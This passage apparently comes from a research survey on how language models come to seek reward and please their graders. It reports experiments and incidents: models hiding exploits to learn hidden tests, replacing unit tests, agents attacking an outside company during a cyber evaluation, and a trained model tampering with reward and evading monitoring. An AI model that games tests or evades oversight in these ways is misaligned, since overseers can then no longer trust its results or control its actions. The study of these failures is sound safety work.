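Metagaming also appears in ordinary use, though rarely. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, its programming agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

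People who discussed the study online disagreed more about what to infer from the reasoning than about whether it existed. One reader asked whether it also appeared in routine work such as fixing bugs. The reply was that the model was often just as preoccupied with what the grader might check, but that very simple coding tasks and short chats contained almost none of this reasoning. One of the researchers warned that the reasoning was often so long and meandering that it fitted several incompatible explanations of the model's actions. Counting mentions of reward is therefore better evidence of what the model thinks about than of why it acts as it does.

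### Awareness that models do not write down

If a model considers its grader without saying so, researchers have to look for signs in its internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite two cases from system cards, the reports that Anthropic publishes on its models. One comes from the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May. They say early versions of this model speculated about what a grader would probably check and adapted their answers to suit it. A monitor of the model's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled reinforcement learning episodes. These signs appeared even when the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

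The second case is Claude Fable 5. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found the model represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to hack, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

The Fable 5 result is the stronger of the two because it comes from an intervention. It suggests the representation was helping the model earn reward. But suppressing part of a network's activity can make it worse at its task, so the lower reward alone doesn't prove that the model was seeking reward. Højmark and colleagues describe both findings as evidence of grader awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

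One critic of the Opus 4.8 card argued that Anthropic underestimated how often the model detected that it was being tested. The critic also objected that many of the evaluators came from the same family of models, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions.

Behavioural evidence supports a similar conclusion. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. Højmark and colleagues note that METR had not detected a higher rate of cheating in any public model with the same test setup. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents that had attacked an outside company during a cybersecurity evaluation seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation was scored.

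### What the experiments cannot separate

Like the definition behind it, the contrastive test doesn't distinguish terminal from instrumental reward-seeking. It also compares the grader only with the authorities the researchers chose. A model could follow its grader over OpenAI's leadership and still give more weight to something the researchers left out, such as the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

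The researchers observed the increase during a single training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. They had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times before the test worked reliably. If another model showed no gap, they couldn't tell whether it ignored its grader or the documents had failed to influence it. Differences in how persuasive the documents are could also make the grader's influence look larger than it is at any one checkpoint, but they are less likely to explain why it grew.

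gpt-oss-120b already favoured its grader by 33 points before Redwood taught it to hack. The experiment doesn't show whether this inclination came from pretraining, finetuning on labelled answers or OpenAI's own reinforcement learning. The earliest o3 checkpoint had also been through some reinforcement learning, so the results don't include a measurement from before that training began.

Neither the contrastive study nor the metagaming study includes a matched comparison with a model trained only on labels. The o3 results show that the model became more sensitive to its grader during reinforcement learning, but they do not show whether the same amount of training on labels would have had a smaller or equal effect. Any training that makes a model more capable might also make it better at working out how it is graded.

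To compare the training methods fairly, researchers could train three copies of one model on the same programming tasks. The first would learn from rewards, the second from correct solutions written by someone else, and the third from its own successful attempts, using the filtered finetuning described earlier. Researchers would stop training each copy when it passed the same share of new tasks, then give all three the contrastive test. If only the first copy moved towards the grader, rewards would be the likely cause. If the third copy moved as well, the important factor might be that the model learned from its own reasoning, whether the update used a reward or a label.

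## How supervised training can teach a model to seek reward

Training on text can produce a model that tries to please a grader, even if no grader ever scores its answers. This differs from the claim that next-token training makes a model care about its own loss. Suppose the training text includes a story about an AI called Max, who says that 7 × 8 is 65 because the marking program accepts that answer. The loss depends on how well the model predicts the story, not on Max's reward. A story in which Max ignores the marking program and answers 56 would give just as low a loss once the model had learned it. But a model trained on many stories like the first may be more likely to try to please a grader when a developer uses it as an AI assistant.

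When the labels are fixed, a model that thinks about its loss can't do better than one that predicts the labels accurately. This is a reason to doubt that supervised training makes models care about their loss, but they could still learn from it to imitate a character who wants reward.

### Documents about reward hacking

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether training on text about reward hacking changes how often a model does it. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents, the first describing a Claude that wants to maximize its reward and hacks whenever it can, and the second describing a Claude that serves the user's intent and never hacks. The two sets mention reward hacking about equally often, and neither contains an example of it. The researchers then trained several pretrained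 models to predict one set or the other. The first set contained 150 million tokens and the second 92 million, but most of the change in hacking came within the first 59 million.

The test tasks gave the models an incentive to cut corners. In one task, the models had to list likely political donors and were told that only the number of people and their wealth would count, so they could pad the list with people who had no interest in giving. The models could reason in a scratchpad that, according to the prompt, nobody would oversee. The table shows the share of responses that hacked the task and the share whose reasoning aimed at maximizing reward.

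| Model | Documents | Hacked the task | Reasoned about maximizing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL | None | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| XL | Claude always hacks | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| XL | Claude never hacks | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| Haiku | None | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| Haiku | Claude always hacks | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Haiku | Claude never hacks | 2.9% | 0.3% |

Training on documents about a Claude that never hacks reduced hacking but slightly increased reasoning about reward. Hu and colleagues think the increase happened because some of the documents describe following the user's intent as the best way to earn reward.

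Not every model followed the pattern. The second-largest model in the series, L, didn't hack more after training on the pro-hacking documents, and the smallest, S, which often went off task, didn't hack less after training on the anti-hacking documents. Some of the criteria were also loose, such as whether a response used pretentious language, so a model could meet them without hacking. In a stricter test, Haiku was shown the code that would grade its Python program. A flaw in that code let the program replace the tests. Before this test, the models had a little reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of their answers. The model trained on pro-hacking documents tried to replace the tests in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model trained on neither set of documents, and was the only one that succeeded.

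More realistic training afterwards removed most of these effects. Attempts to replace the tests fell to zero or close to it after either supervised finetuning on conversations or reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers. The models still reasoned about reward slightly more often than models that had never seen the documents, but after supervised finetuning the difference was under one percentage point. The effects generally survived reinforcement learning better than supervised finetuning. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because supervised finetuning trains the model on text from elsewhere, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own writing.

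The experiment gave the documents far more weight than such text would have in ordinary pretraining, because the models were trained on them three times at the very end. It also made the models somewhat worse at their tasks. The experiment shows that training on descriptions of a reward-seeking Claude can be enough to make a model act a little like one, but it doesn't show that scattered remarks about AI and reward on the web have the same effect.

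### Correct answers with the wrong reasoning

Finetuning can also teach reward hacking even when every answer in the training data is honest. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini wrote programs for problems that came with several tests, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, a program had to treat the faulty test as a special case. The system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, and warned that it wouldn't get a reward otherwise. The model special-cased 28% of the time with this prompt.

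The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, kept only honest ones and checked them by hand, which left 146 examples. They then finetuned the model on these examples, including the reasoning, but removed the system prompt that had encouraged hacking. On new problems of the same kind, the finetuned model hacked significantly more than the original. When they left the system prompt in place during training, hacking fell.

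The reasoning is the likely cause. Half of the honest examples mentioned the tests, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% included an observation that a test was wrong. In one, the model considered using conditional logic to get around the incorrect expectations but wrote the correct program. Without the system prompt, nothing in the example explains this focus on tests, so the model learns to think about passing tests unprompted. Removing the prompt is roughly the reverse of inoculation prompting.

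A made-up calculation shows how honest examples could increase hacking. Suppose a model thinks about passing the tests in 10% of its attempts and special-cases in half of those, so it hacks 5% of the time. After finetuning, it thinks about the tests in 50% of its attempts but special-cases in only 20% of those, because every training example ends honestly. It now hacks 10% of the time. If the model had already thought about the tests in 90% of its attempts, the same finetuning would have reduced its hacking from 45% to 10%.

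Azarbal and colleagues found consistent results when they finetuned other models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. GPT-4o hacked more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates, hacked less. But every model hacked more after training without the system prompt than after training with it. These results also make it unlikely that the whole effect is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output through patterns unrelated to the trait's meaning. This generally requires the two models to share the same starting point.

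Turner, who had suggested the experiment's central idea, took the result as evidence for his view that training strengthens the thoughts behind an answer as well as the answer. One reader thought this combined two claims. The reader accepted that finetuning makes the written reasoning more likely, but was unsure whether it strengthens the computations inside the network that first produced that reasoning, because gradient descent makes whatever change most easily produces the same words. Several readers asked for a version of the experiment that trained on the answers alone, to test whether the written reasoning causes the effect, and Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable.

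The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today, and they tested it only on this coding task. But the result weakens one safety argument for supervised finetuning, that a developer who checks every answer doesn't need to worry about the grader. The experiment measured only hacking, so it doesn't show whether the finetuned models would follow a grader that rewarded something else.

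### Three models built to please someone

For that question, the best evidence comes from the three models that Højmark and colleagues built to check their contrastive test. They finetuned copies of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership, in four steps:

1. They put the model in a workspace whose documents gave the conflicting wishes of all three, and a system prompt told it to act for one of them. Each attempt ended in an action, such as a code edit or a recommendation.
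2. A second model kept only the attempts whose final action matched what the chosen authority wanted.
3. They removed the instruction and had the model rewrite its reasoning, so that pleasing the authority appeared as its own goal and not as something it had been told to do.
4. They finetuned the model on the rewritten attempts.

The third step changes the reason for an action without changing the action. The researchers checked the results by asking the models about their preferences and watching their choices in new workspaces of the same kind, then gave them the contrastive test on short Python tasks. The grader-pleasing model used list comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the invented documents said the grader preferred them than when they said the users did.

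The original gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 29 points on this comparison, and the copy that Redwood Research trained with reinforcement learning to hack tests had a gap of 83. Supervised finetuning thus widened the gap about as much as reinforcement learning did, which shows that training with a cross-entropy loss can produce a strong and fairly general tendency to follow a grader. The two results don't show that the methods are equally likely to cause reward-seeking by accident, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose examples of grader-pleasing, whereas Redwood's model was rewarded only for passing tests.

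The result was weaker for the user-pleasing model, which favoured users on the short Python tasks but leaned slightly towards the grader on the other three evaluations, with average log-odds gaps between −0.1 and −0.5. Højmark and colleagues give several reasons. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and earlier versions of their models often fell back on OpenAI's ranking of instructions, which puts company policy above users' requests. The user-pleasing model had also learned its role least well of the three. Its lean towards the grader shrank as the researchers added more varied data and trained for longer, so a better version might have lost it. Even this version had moved towards users compared with the original gpt-oss-120b.

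The researchers treat the result as a fault of this particular model, which seems reasonable. The result also suggests that an existing habit of following the grader can persist through finetuning meant to replace it.

### The self-fulfilling hypothesis

Pretraining data may happen to include material that teaches a model to please its grader, even though no commercial laboratory would deliberately finetune an assistant to do so. Novels, news articles and research papers often describe AI systems that pursue reward, deceive people or resist being switched off. According to the self-fulfilling hypothesis, a model learns from such text how AI systems behave, learns in later training that it is one, and then behaves as it would predict an AI system to behave. If some of that behaviour earns reward, reinforcement learning strengthens it. Turner cites this hypothesis as one reason he now thinks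 reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, but he called self-fulfilling misalignment still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

The most direct test changes a model's pretraining text, before any assistant training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four models with 6.9 billion weights each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained the first on ordinary web text and the second on text with material about AI filtered out, which removed about 9% of the pretraining text. They trained the other two on ordinary text with about 1% invented documents added, showing AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

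The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned but useful for goals such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. There were two sets of questions, and the invented documents covered situations like those in only one set.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
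|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI material filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, and adding good examples helped much more. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. With two options, guessing would give 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% only brings the model to chance, and there was no rise on the other questions. The filtered model's lower rate supports the hypothesis better, although removing all discussion of AI also removes much that is unrelated to misbehaviour.

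Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same supervised finetuning and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained with added documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, the opposite of what a simple version of the hypothesis predicts. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that represents it more clearly. They did find lasting harm when they added documents about badly behaved AI in other ways.

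Anthropic reports a similar benefit from training its own models on good examples. Documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AI systems behaving admirably, improved the models' behaviour on tests that had little in common with the training material.

None of these results is specifically about reward-seeking. Tice and colleagues asked about things like deception, flattery and power, and a model's choice between two written options doesn't show what it would do with a grader it could fool. The filter also removed discussion of AI in general. A closer test would remove only the claim that AI systems want reward.

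### How easily later training overrides the text

If a few later examples can outweigh a large body of text, stereotypes in the pretraining data matter less. Baines, Bostock and colleagues tested this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), using a fictional job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. They trained each model on 190 million tokens of documents about either dispatchers who maximize profit or dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. Each model then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which profit and the charter led to the same choice.

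When the two motives later called for different actions, the model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the one trained on documents about profit maximized profit 92% of the time. The examples fit both motives, much as a correct answer key does for the arithmetic model, and the documents determined which one each model adopted.

The researchers then replaced 164 (2%) of the examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model maximized profit only 46% of the time. In conversation, the charter model's answers still showed knowledge of the rules and stated a preference for them over profit. Jose and Stastny found a similar mismatch between a model's statements about hacking and the effect that learning to hack had on it.

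Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' influence, although neither it nor supervised finetuning had favoured either motive. When the model answered without written reasoning, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised finetuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning. When the model reasoned first, it often considered the charter, sometimes quoting it, and then chose profit anyway.

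Evidence from reward hacking itself is mixed. Jose and Stastny's documents in favour of hacking didn't prevent the wider misbehaviour that came with it. But according to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues eliminated that misbehaviour with documents that broke the link between reward hacking and being bad.

The ship result suggests that a few clear examples could undo the stereotype of reward-seeking AI behind the self-fulfilling hypothesis, provided that they favoured doing what people want over what the grader rewards. Reinforcement learning can't supply such examples, because the reward follows the grader whenever the grader and the developer's wishes disagree. The cases that could settle the motive therefore all favour the grader. A small share of faulty environments could override stories about honest AI, but would confirm stories about reward-seeking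 AI. Baines and colleagues didn't test reward as a motive, so this is an inference from their result.

### From a concept to a habit

Supervised training could supply the idea of seeking reward, and reinforcement learning could then make a model use it more often. Hu and colleagues ran a small experiment combining the two stages. After training models on their documents, they finetuned them on helpful conversations, after which all the models reasoned very little about reward. They then used reinforcement learning with a grader that accepted hacks as well as proper solutions. All the models began to hack more, but those trained on documents about a reward-seeking Claude reasoned about reward much more often than the rest. The documents' effect had therefore persisted through the finetuning on conversations, though it became visible only with reinforcement learning.

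The documents raised the share of Haiku's responses that reasoned about maximizing reward from 0.1% to 4.5%. In the toy model of reward-seeking described earlier, a model starting at 0.1% would need about 3,060 environments for such thoughts to spread to half of its attempts, while one starting at 4.5% would need only about 70. The calculation ignores any training in between, and the numbers of environments are only illustrative, but they show how a small amount of learning from text could make a large difference later.

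In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train a model on 80 environments known to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model attacked computer systems without permission, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. It appeared to seek reward within the current episode. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue reward beyond the episode.

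This counts slightly against the idea that such a model is playing a science fiction villain, since fictional AI systems usually fight to survive. It is equally consistent with the model playing the narrower stereotype of an AI that only wants its reward and with reinforcement learning having taught the motive directly. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the model had been pretrained on ordinary text.

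To separate them, researchers could take the models from Tice and colleagues, with and without text about AI, and train both on the same faulty graders. If only the model trained on text about AI began to pursue whatever its grader rewards, the text would have supplied something that reinforcement learning couldn't easily create. These models may be too small to reason well about graders, though. The contrastive test would also need care, because its invented documents explain what graders reward and would give the filtered model the knowledge that filtering had kept out of its training data.
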